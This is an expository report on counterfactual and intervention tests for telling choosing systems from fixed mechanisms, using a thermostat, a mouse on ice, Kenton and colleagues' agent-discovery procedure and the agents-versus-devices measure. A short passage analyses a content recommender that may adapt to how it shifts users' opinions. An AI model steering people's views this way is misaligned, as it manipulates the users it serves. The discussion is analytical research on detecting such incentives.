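# Telling a chooser from a mechanism with counterfactual and intervention tests

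## What choosing means for a machine or an animal

Counterfactual and intervention tests are ways of finding out whether a system selects among options or only reacts to its inputs. Psychologists use them on rats, neuroscientists on brains, and computer scientists on trained neural networks. A household thermostat senses the temperature of a room, compares it with the number set on a dial, and switches a heater on or off to keep the room near that number. This is enough to make it an agent under some textbook definitions. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes one from Russell and Norvig's handbook of artificial intelligence, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Still, few people would say that a thermostat chooses to heat the room.

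The thermostat might not be choosing because it doesn't represent what would follow from its actions. It holds a current temperature reading and a setting, but nothing in it represents the room an hour from now with the heater on or off. In this report, a mechanism is a system, like the thermostat, whose output follows from its input by a fixed rule, with no comparison of options. A chooser is a system that selects an action because of what it represents as following from that action and from its alternatives. Choosers are physical things too, so they differ from mechanisms only in how their output comes about.

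### Choice as a computation

In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2009) imagines a virtual world that runs as a computer program. The program specifies the starting conditions and how to calculate every later moment, so only one history can unfold. A simulated agent in this world has some fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It assigns a positive value to the fruit and a negative value to the fall, so it moves right. For Drescher, choice is the process of working out what would happen under each available action and selecting an action by how desirable the result would be.

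Drescher argues that an agent can really choose even if its program settled the move before any reasoning took place. If that were a reason to deny that the agent chose, he says, it would also show that a computer never really adds up a list of numbers, since the total is fixed in advance there too. In a passage from *Good and Real* (2006) that Tom Clark quotes in his review of the book, Drescher adds that a motor exerts force even if the outcome of its spinning was predetermined.

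The agent stays off the cliff because it reasons about moving left, an option it never takes. Without that reasoning, it may well walk over the edge. Drescher compares the agent with one that acts at random and with a fatalist, which does nothing in particular because it believes the future is fixed anyway. Both are worse at getting what they want. A designer who wanted effective agents would therefore build in the choice process, and we could expect natural selection to produce it too.

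Drescher offers no formal theory of the central conditional, "if the agent did this, that would be the case". He mentions proposals by David Lewis and Judea Pearl but doubts that they are necessarily the right ones for choosing, because of cases like Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. An open box beside it holds a thousand. Taking both boxes cannot change what is in either, but Drescher holds that the player should take only the closed box, because the million would then be there, even though the act does not cause it to be there. Many people disagree. The dispute matters little for a rat pressing a lever, because the press causes the food to arrive. But it means that a test which varies only what an action causes could overlook a system that acts for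 the sake of something it cannot cause.

In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview in Reason, the philosopher Daniel Dennett credits Drescher with distinguishing "choice machines" from "situation-action machines". A situation-action machine has rules of the form "in situation X, do A". A thermostat, for example, has two such rules. Dennett compares this kind of machine to a person who keeps a list in a wallet, looks up each important decision and does what the list prescribes, without knowing why. A choice machine anticipates the likely outcome of each option and picks by how much it values them.

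The distinction concerns the process that produces behaviour, so a machine that chooses and one that follows a rule can behave the same way. Suppose the simulated agent is again between the fruit and the cliff, with the fruit on its right. The rule "walk towards fruit" sends it right, and so would predicting and comparing outcomes. If the fruit and the cliff swap sides, both kinds of machine go left. Their behaviour can differ if the agent has learned elsewhere that this fruit makes it ill. A choice machine can combine that fact with its prediction of reaching the fruit and stay where it is, while the rule-follower keeps walking towards the fruit until something changes its rule. Even this is not conclusive, since a longer list of rules could include one for fruit that causes illness. For any finite set of trials, some list of rules reproduces everything a choice machine does. A good test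 therefore needs situations for which neither a designer nor past learning is likely to have supplied a rule.

### Rival accounts

Drescher's comparison with addition does not persuade many philosophers, because choosing seems to require that more than one course was open, while adding a list of numbers does not require that the total could have been different. Christian List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, sets out the standard argument that either there are no free actions or determinism is false, since a free action requires that the agent can do otherwise and determinism implies that the agent cannot. The usual support for the second premise is that nobody can alter the past or the laws of nature, which under determinism together fix everything that anyone does. Some compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be real,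 respond by denying that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers are unwilling to accept this denial.

Helen Steward extends the argument beyond human free will in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). On her view, to act is to settle, at the time of acting, something that was unsettled until then, and many animals do this whenever they move their bodies. If determinism were true, nothing would be left to settle, so there would be no agents. Drescher's simulated agent would be calculating about options it never had.

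No experiment on behaviour, brains or networks can decide whether a chooser could have acted differently under exactly the same conditions. A researcher can put a rat in the same maze twice, but cannot return every atom of the rat to its earlier position to see whether it turns the other way. A program whose random numbers are fixed, running on a machine that computes exactly, gives the same output every time. Steward's condition would seem to exclude such a program before any testing starts, however elaborate its comparison of options. Adding true randomness would not obviously help. List raises the same worry about quantum events in the brain, since it takes a further argument to show that they add anything besides chance.

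List accepts that choosing requires alternatives but denies that determinism removes them. He rejects the simple reading on which "she can do otherwise" means only "she would succeed if she tried", because that could be true even of someone whose deep obsession leaves them unable to try. He wants "can" to mean real possibility, and he defends this by separating two levels of description. A physical state specifies the world in full. An agential state describes a person and their surroundings in the coarser terms of psychology, and many physical states can realise the same agential state.

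Let σ be the function that takes each physical state to the agential state it realises. Under determinism, any two physical histories that coincide up to a time *t* are identical throughout. Suppose two physical histories, *h* and *h′*, differ from the start in the positions of a few molecules, but the difference is too small to be psychological, so their agential histories, σ(*h*) and σ(*h′*), coincide up to *t*. Afterwards, the person orders tea in *h* and coffee in *h′*. The agential history branches even though neither physical history does, because the same agential past continues to tea in one case and to coffee in the other. Both orders were therefore possible for the agent.

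The mathematics is fine, but critics dispute whether this is the kind of possibility that choosing requires. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts bear on what is possible for an agent. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model on assumptions to which List's approach is committed, and derives from physical determinism that agents cannot do otherwise.

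A plainer worry is that coarse descriptions produce branches too easily. If a room is described only as "about 20 degrees", the heater may either come on next or stay off, but nobody would credit the thermostat with alternatives on that ground. List (2025) can reply that branching is not enough. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he also requires causal control and intentional agency, which he judges by whether beliefs and goals explain the system well (an idea he takes from Dennett's "intentional stance"). The requirement of intentional agency excludes the thermostat, with very little help from the branching requirement.

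Causal control is the part of List's account that experimenters can test. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not perform the action without that state, and would perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. Researchers can check counterfactuals like these in animals and in networks. Their results do not bear on whether the branching of agential histories should be called an ability to do otherwise.

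Barandiaran and colleagues object that a goal set by a programmer may not belong to the agent. Drescher's agent, for example, seeks fruit because a programmer gave fruit a positive value. They set three conditions for agency. The system must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, it must be an active source of what happens between the two, and it must regulate that activity by norms. In their full definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a consequence. Very simple cell-like systems meet this definition, but robots as people usually build them do not, because their parts are connected mechanically and a designer or an observer has to count them as one thing with one job. Some individuals must define themselves, because if every individual needed an observer to pick it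 out, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

The condition about activity is harder to define than it looks. Spending energy is a poor sign of action, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding is surely something the bird does.

On this view, the thermostat fails. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, whereas an organism's processes help to maintain the organism itself. They also count Barandiaran and colleagues among those who treat self-stabilisation as enough for agency, and object that flames and hurricanes are stable too. That seems a little unfair, because Barandiaran and colleagues' definition also requires the system to define its own identity.

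The self-maintenance view classifies systems differently from Drescher's. A primitive cell can be an agent without comparing any options, while a chess program that compares millions of positions is not one, because none of its moves helps to keep it in existence. One could accept both accounts, since Drescher explains how a system selects an action, while Barandiaran and colleagues ask whose goal the action serves. Counterfactual and intervention tests mainly address selection, and can show that a goal represented inside a system steers what it does. Changing a reward or stimulating a neuron reveals little about whether the goal is the system's own, because that depends on how the system came to have the goal and how it keeps itself going.

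### Policy, intervention and counterfactual in a heated room

A diagram of the thermostat's room can also illustrate the vocabulary of the tests. An arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects.

```
dial setting ---------> heater ---------> temperature in an hour
                          ^                    ^       ^
                          |                    |       |
temperature now ----------+--------------------+       |


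|
weather outside ---------------------------------------+
```

A policy is the rule, learned or built in, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to run the heater when the temperature is below the dial setting and leave it off otherwise. In the diagram, the policy is how the two arrows into "heater" combine.

Suppose that an hour of heating adds 3 degrees and that the weather takes away *L* degrees. With *H* equal to 1 when the heater runs and 0 when it does not:

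temperature in an hour = temperature now + 3*H* − *L*

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Someone who tapes the heater's switch in the "on" position intervenes on the heater. In a causal diagram, this removes the arrows into the heater and keeps the arrow out of it. Intervening is different from observing that the heater is on. Someone who only reads a winter's records will find that the heater runs mostly when the room is cold, and could conclude that heaters make rooms cold. Taping the switch on during random hours would correct the mistake.

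A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Suppose a room was at 17 degrees, the heater ran, and an hour later the room was at 19. The heater added 3 degrees, so the loss to the weather was *L* = 17 + 3 − 19 = 1. With the same loss but no heating (*H* = 0), the room would have been at 16 degrees. Nobody can rerun that hour to check, so this answer depends on the equation being correct. In practice, experimenters intervene on many similar occasions and compare the results.

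Before acting, Drescher's agent makes this kind of prediction for each action it considers. An experimenter studying the agent asks a further counterfactual question: what would the agent have done if its actions had led to different outcomes?

Watching a system is the easiest way to look for an answer, but also the weakest. A full record of the thermostat shows its policy at every temperature that occurred, but it cannot show whether a rule or a comparison of outcomes produced each switch, for the same reason that the fruit and cliff examples could not.

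A more informative test changes the world around the system. If a cooler is wired to the switch in place of the heater, the thermostat turns it on at 17 degrees and keeps it running as the room gets colder. A person at the same switch would also turn it on at first, but would stop soon after feeling the cold air. Stopping doesn't prove choice, though, because an engineer could add a rule that cuts the power whenever the temperature has fallen for ten minutes. The thermostat would then pass this test without any understanding of what a cooler does.

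The remaining test is to change the system's internal state. If a researcher bends the metal strip that serves as an old thermostat's sensor so that it registers a warm room, the heater goes off. This establishes that the reading controls the switch. To get evidence of choosing, the researcher would have to find an internal state that stands for an expected outcome, change only that state, and see the action change to suit. The thermostat has no such state. A brain or a neural network may have one, but the researcher still has to show that the altered state stands for the outcome and not, say, just the impulse to act.

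## Would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

Wiring a cooler to the thermostat's switch is one case of a more general test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the test to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The definition builds on Dennett's view that reasons move agents to act. A firm, for instance, sets the price that it expects to bring the most profit, and would set another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Measuring how well the rock stops the water would not reveal that its fit is an accident.

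The definition does not include representing outcomes or comparing options, so an agent in this sense may not be a chooser. A few modified thermostats will show how different the two can be.

### A mouse on slippery ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (*D*). The ground is icy, so its final position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

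A mouse that goes right can get the cheese by arriving there when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its chances are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1. This swaps the two figures, and a mouse that learns of the move starts going left. Returning the cheese to the right and changing the ice so that *p* = 0.25 has the same effect, because the mouse now usually lands on the side it did not choose. In general, going right has an advantage of (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) over going left, so the better choice reverses whenever one of the two probabilities crosses one half.

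Kenton and colleagues express this in a causal diagram with two layers. The choice, the position and the cheese are object-level variables, which take a value on each trial. Every object-level variable has one mechanism variable, which fixes how it responds to its causes. ("Mechanism" here does not mean the opposite of a chooser.) The mechanism variable is *p* for the position, *q* for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice.

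```
one trial:     choice D ---------> position X --------> cheese U
                  ^                    ^                    ^
                  |                    |                    |
all trials:    decision rule         ice (p)           placement (q)
                  ^                    |                    |
                  |                    |                    |
                  +--------------------+--------------------+
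```

In practice, object-level and mechanism interventions differ in whether the mouse has time to learn from them. An experimenter who pushes the mouse into the left square on a single trial intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse's rule cannot adjust. To intervene on a mechanism variable, the experimenter changes the ice on every trial. The experimenter then waits until the mouse has finished learning and works out its new rule from many further trials.

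### Two cuts

The arrows in the diagram come from a procedure called leave-one-out discovery. The experimenter picks a possible cause and a possible effect, fixes every other variable by intervention, and sets the possible cause to different values. If the effect's distribution ever changes, the experimenter draws an arrow from the cause to the effect. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables.

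That is a lot of work even for the mouse. If each of its six variables had only two settings, the experimenter would have to observe each variable under all 32 combinations of the other five. That makes 192 conditions, and many of them would need enough trials for the mouse to learn what had changed. Faster procedures usually need further assumptions. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, says in the comments on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum announcement of the paper that he does not expect anyone to run an algorithm that lists all the agents around them. He thinks the main value is that someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise.

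The arrows show that the mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but not which of them the mouse cares about. It might simply like being on the right. To find out, the experimenter cuts variables off from their effects. Cutting the choice off from the position, for example, means changing the ice on every trial so that the mouse's position no longer depends on what it chose. Take any arrow between two mechanism variables, running from that of *W* to that of *V*. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow terminal if it meets two conditions:

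1. The mechanism of *V* still responds to the mechanism of *W* in some setting where *W* has no effects.
2. The mechanism of *V* never responds to the mechanism of *W* in settings where *V* has no effects.

If condition 1 is met, *W* matters for its own sake, and if condition 2 is met, *V* adapts because of what it can cause.

The arrow from the cheese's placement to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut for condition 1. For condition 2, the experimenter makes the mouse's position random regardless of its choice. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to prefer a different side, so its rule doesn't change. The arrow from the ice to the rule fails condition 1, because the mouse wants to be on the right only to get cheese. If it is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, it has no reason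 to care how the ice works.

The last step turns the labelled diagram into a game graph, which shows what each agent decides and for what purpose. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism variable, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism variable. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

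Asking this question can reveal influence that a designer has missed. In 2021, Everitt and others considered a content recommender that is scored on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Since real clicks did not count, the recommender seemed to gain nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if recommended content affected people's opinions differently. If the developers fitted the user model to past clicks, as is common, a different effect would have changed the model, the clicks it predicts and the policy trained on those predictions. On that reading, the recommender does adapt to how it influences people.

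### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct game graph, but only under five assumptions. Their abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, makes the claim only for a given set of variables "and under certain assumptions".

The most demanding assumption is that agents always play a best response, meaning that after any set of mechanism interventions, each agent adopts the policy with the highest expected utility, given how everything else works. Real mice do not always choose the best policy. The assumption also requires agents to be aware of the interventions, because an agent cannot adapt its policy to a change it has not detected. This makes a negative result hard to interpret. A mouse that still goes right after the cheese has moved may be following a fixed rule, or it may not know that the cheese has moved.

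Two further technical assumptions are that agents break ties between equally good rules consistently, so that they never switch without a reason, and that the experimenter can make a variable depend on its causes in any way.

A fourth assumption is that only decisions have mechanism variables that terminal arrows enter. The paper describes this as a weak form of a popular principle in causal research, but it matters a great deal for telling choosers from mechanisms, because the proof relies on it to prevent the procedure from labelling a non-decision as a decision. The theorem therefore assumes, and cannot show, that everything that adapts for the sake of its effects really decides. According to the paper, the procedure will still find decisions with weaker assumptions under suitable conditions, but may also report some that do not exist.

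The remaining assumption concerns how decisions and utilities connect, and it fails in two cases. If a person and a robot share one utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent. The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's action affects only Bob's payoff, and Bob's action affects Ann's payoff. Ann's action has no effect on her own payoff, so the procedure labels it as chance. But Bob may adapt to Ann's policy, and she could choose her policy with that in mind. Newcomb's problem has a similar structure, because the predictor responds to the player's policy, while the act of taking one box doesn't change what is in it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the two-layer diagrams to show how a range of decision theories differ. The diagrams can therefore represent these cases, even though the labelling procedure misses some of the agents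 in them.

### The thermostat and its designer

The thermostat can be modeled with two object-level variables, the switch and the temperature an hour later. The switch's mechanism variable is the rule "run when the room is below the setting". The temperature's mechanism variable includes the effect of an hour of running, a gain of 3 degrees. Replacing the heater with a cooler changes that gain to a loss of 3 degrees. The rule stays the same, so no arrow leads into the switch's mechanism variable, and the procedure finds no decision and no agent.

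A thermostat responds to the temperature, but the way it responds never changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses a thermostat to argue that responsiveness is not enough to show learning.

The verdict changes if the model includes the person who designed the thermostat. A designer who knew about the cooler would have built a device that runs when the room is too warm, so the rule now depends on what the switch does. The arrow is also terminal, because a designer who knew that the switch would be connected to nothing would have no reason to prefer either rule. Kenton and colleagues accept this result. They count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, and hold that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

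Their example of a thermometer shows how much the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a model with the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision, since people would have made a different one if they measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is its utility. Each answer makes some sense as a description of what the designer did. But a thermometer chooses nothing, so such a result means little until the experimenter says what the model includes.

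Ryan Carey raised a related doubt in the comments on the paper. He doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that people would have evolved a different reflex under other conditions, so he traces the reflex to a decision by evolution, much as he traces the thermostat's agency to its designers. He would say the same of the ant. Roman Leventov, in the LessWrong discussion *discovering agents*, finds it odd to call a system plus its creation process an agent, because most people think of agents as physical things.

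Everitt suggests the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves and do not just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This is the sense of agency to use when looking for choosers, because if a designer compared the options, the designer made the choice.

### A thermostat that corrects itself

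Suppose an engineer adds a circuit that reverses the thermostat's rule whenever the temperature moves away from the setting, and someone then replaces the heater with a cooler. At 17 degrees the device switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the circuit reverses the rule. From then on the cooler runs only when the room is too warm. The device has adapted without its designer's help, so by the informal definition it is an agent.

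The formal definition is stricter. If the switch is disconnected, only the weather changes the temperature. In a mild week the room drifts towards the setting and the rule does not change. In a cold week the room drifts away from the setting, and the circuit keeps reversing the rule even though neither version affects the temperature. The rule still responds to the temperature after the switch is disconnected, which violates condition 2, so the procedure does not count the switch as a decision.

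A better circuit would pass both cuts. It could run some hours with the switch on and some with it off, compare the average change in temperature, and reverse the rule only if running the machine turns out to cool the room. With the switch disconnected, the two averages would be the same in the long run whatever the weather, so the rule would stay as it was.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a very similar system, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what it picked and earned in the first. When they combine the rounds into a single two-layer diagram, a terminal arrow runs from the way rewards work to the policy. The algorithm's pick counts as a decision, and the reward as its utility.

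*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a more sophisticated controller than the self-correcting thermostat. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible systems and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It treats its own past actions as interventions, so in the heated room, having turned the switch on would be no evidence about which machine is attached, but the change in temperature afterwards would be. Suppose the room cools during an hour of running with probability 0.1 if the machine is a heater and 0.8 if it is a cooler. Starting from even odds, one hour of cooling raises the probability that the machine is a cooler to 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, and a second raises it to about 98%.

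This controller stores something about what its switch does and acts accordingly, so Drescher could probably accept it as a very simple choice machine. A harder case for the definition is a learner that only strengthens whatever it did just before a reward. It never represents what its action leads to, yet its policy will also change after a swap. The bandit diagram is the same whether or not the learner represents outcomes, so the definition cannot separate the two kinds. Outcome devaluation, a method from animal psychology, is meant to do so. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more generally that behaviour alone is not enough to judge agency, partly because circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could.

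Later work has made the definition more demanding. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution (Darwinian), experience (Skinnerian), planning (Popperian) and learning from others (Gregorian). The self-correcting thermostat is Skinnerian, and choosing in Drescher's sense seems to begin with planning. They also propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. Speed looks especially useful, because a planner that hears about the cooler can change course before the room gets cold, while a system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes first.

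The range of changes a system can cope with also matters. A thermostat that copes with one swap needs to store only whether the machine heats or cools the room, but a system that copes with hundreds of different changes must contain much more information about how things work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that keeps its losses small across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof recovers the model from the agent's policies under the various changes, which does not show that the agent consults a model when it acts.

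If a system's utility is constant, every policy is a best response, so even an ordinary thermostat counts as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) excludes the thermostat by calling an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanism variables. The paper also defines agents relative to a standard of rationality, which the system must meet in every setting the model allows. If that standard is an exact best response, it is very hard to meet. Suppose a room is at 19.8 degrees and loses 1 degree an hour, the dial is set to 20, and the heater adds 3 degrees an hour. Running the heater for an hour brings the room to 21.8, and leaving it off brings it to 18.8, which is closer to 20. A thermostat that can switch only once an hour should therefore leave the heater off, but its rule turns it on.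 A test that requires only some adaptation lets trial-and-error gadgets pass, while one that requires perfect adaptation excludes almost everything, including mice.

### Frozen policies

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Training usually ends, and the policy then stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the learned policy generally is not. That policy would change only if someone retrained it.

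This may seem too strict for a policy that looks flexible. Imagine a network that has learned, on the original ice, to step towards any cheese it can see. If the cheese moves, the network follows it. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on whether the diagram includes what the network sees. If it does, the rule is still "step towards the cheese". If it doesn't, the rule records only how often the network goes each way, and that has changed.

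The network fails the formal test in both cases. With *p* = 0.25, it would keep stepping towards the cheese and sliding away from it. If its steps had no effect on its position, it would still step towards the cheese, so even the more generous diagram violates condition 2. The cuts improve on the one-sentence definition here because they distinguish following a cue from acting for a result.

The choice of variables remains a problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism variable. It gives a version of the mouse example with the same causal structure but no variables labelled as mechanisms, and the procedure no longer finds an agent. It also argues that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer and is too theoretical to apply. It instead proposes scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour, but acknowledges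 that testing under interventions may better separate true goals from ones that merely fit the data.

Everitt had already partly answered the first complaint by saying that, in a repeated game, the object-level variables are enough to produce a natural division into two layers. But Leventov points out that this assumes policies change slowly, over many rounds, while people can reconsider a whole policy after a single event.

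Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame, meaning prior commitments about where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. For example, a fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the same input always has to give the same output. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they also suggest that researchers could select frames by how well they predict or explain. Once two researchers agree on a frame, the swapped-heater test also gives them the same result. Abel and colleagues do establish that calling a system "an agent" or "not an agent" is incomplete without specifying the frame.

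An agent's boundary is hard to draw even inside a training process. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. If the effects of actions change but the critic is held fixed, the actor's policy stays the same, because the actor only follows the critic's ratings. The critic adapts, but its aim is to predict accurately. The procedure therefore finds two agents, neither of which has reward as its utility, although the system as a whole pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues note that a coarser diagram with a single reward-seeking agent is also accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues justify this by showing that the coarse model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. Testing only the parts of a system could therefore miss that the whole system is a chooser.

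### When the prompt announces the change

The weights of a large language model normally stay fixed while people use it, so it is also a frozen policy. Yet if someone explains in its prompt that two buttons have swapped functions, it may well press the other one.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, would count this as limited adaptation. Building on Kenton and colleagues' definition, they define functional agency as generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions relate to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. In their examples, a thermostat can neither model outcomes nor adapt, a language model adapts to its context, a robotic gripper can update its policy's parameters after a failed grasp, and a human can reflect on how to learn. Requiring a system to represent outcomes brings the definition much closer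 to choosing. But Miehling and colleagues credit language models only with correlations between prompts and responses, and swapping buttons alone cannot show what a model represents.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. The neural network is a fixed function while it runs, but the course of action it produces for a task did not exist until the task arrived. On this view, the network generates a policy for the task, and the policy is what adapts.

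If telling a person about the cooler is a fair way to make them aware of it, then so is telling a language model. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans adjust when suitably informed, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. One objection is that a prompt is just another input, and that a language model is a fixed function that maps prompts to responses, much as the thermostat maps temperatures to switch positions. But someone could also describe a person as a fixed function of everything that has ever happened to them, and nobody would conclude from this that people cannot adapt.

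It doesn't follow that every language model passes, because a model would also have to pass the cuts. Suppose a model controls the mouse and the prompt gives the location of the cheese. The experimenter then adds that the controls are disconnected. If the model's answers still follow the cheese, it fails condition 2. But the model might have taken the disconnection into account and named the cheese's side anyway, since there is no penalty for doing so. Adding a small penalty for every move would help, because a system that acts for the sake of the cheese would then have a reason to stop moving when the controls are disconnected.

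Adaptation within the context can matter more than changes to the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, on 109 tasks from four benchmarks. Keeping earlier experience in the context gave the largest gain of any single method, and adding reinforcement learning that updates the weights improved the average further. A test that counted only weight changes would therefore have missed the largest source of adaptation. But agents that relied on past experience in context often skipped inspecting the task and checking their work. Updating the weights helped to restore these habits. An agent without them could easily overlook a heater that had become a cooler.

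Some researchers now change the rules of an environment when they test or train models. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes tasks whose prompts tell the model that one rule of its environment has changed, which is close to a mechanism intervention with awareness. *Code over Words* (2026) addresses what it calls semantic inertia, in which a model falls back on associations from its training after the rules of a world have changed. It trains a language model on pairs of identical grids with contradictory rules, so that the model cannot get the answer from the grid's appearance alone. The model writes a short program that predicts what each move would do under the current rules, and a conventional planner uses that program to search for a good sequence of moves. When the rules change, the model writes a new program and the planner searches again.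 Because the planner compares the outcomes, anyone can inspect the comparison. If a language model picks its own moves, a change in its answers does not show whether it compared outcomes at all.

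## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Someone who cannot see whether a system compares outcomes can still ask how well a goal predicts what it does. The idea goes back to Dennett's work on chess computers. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict such a machine's next move. From the physical stance, an opponent uses the laws of physics to work out how the machine's electrical state will change, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, and works out the most rational move given that information and those goals. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict except from the intentional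 stance.

People take the intentional stance all the time. They expect a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese, without knowing anything about mouse brains. The stance also works on a thermostat. If you assume it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, you will correctly predict that the heater comes on.

Attributing beliefs and desires can also correctly predict the behaviour of objects that choose nothing. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants more than anything to stay there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, and it does. Dennett rules out the lectern because attributing the belief and desire adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and made up the belief and desire to fit.

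A goal has to predict behaviour better than some alternative, and the result depends on which alternative is used. One formal measure compares goals with simple rules, and another compares them with random behaviour. The two measures give very different results for a thermostat.

### Goals against rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the physical and intentional stances into two rival descriptions of the same behaviour. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system described by the function that it optimises. Orseau and colleagues put many possible devices into one mixture and many possible agents into another. Each mixture gives a probability to the outputs that the system actually produced, by averaging over its members. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

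```
                               P(outputs | agents)
P(agent | outputs) = ------------------------------------------
                     P(outputs | agents) + P(outputs | devices)
```

Experimenters tried this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenters choose.

A device in this world reacts only to its last move and to the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The first time the triangle is in a situation, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move on all *n* earlier visits, the mixture gives that move a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4), which is 2/5 after one visit and 10/13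 after nine.

An agent knows the whole map and wants to reach one particular balloon. At each step it makes a best move towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over the four balloons and over values of ε, so the mixture includes agents of every level of competence.

The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to a path. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a gap of *d* makes the better description *e*ᵈ times as probable.

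| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

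The straight path favours an agent over a device by more than 900 to 1. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the blue balloon is so hard to reach that even an inefficient route to it is good evidence of a goal. For the path with a change of target, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals. Agents with one fixed goal would have scored 92.14, a worse score than the devices.

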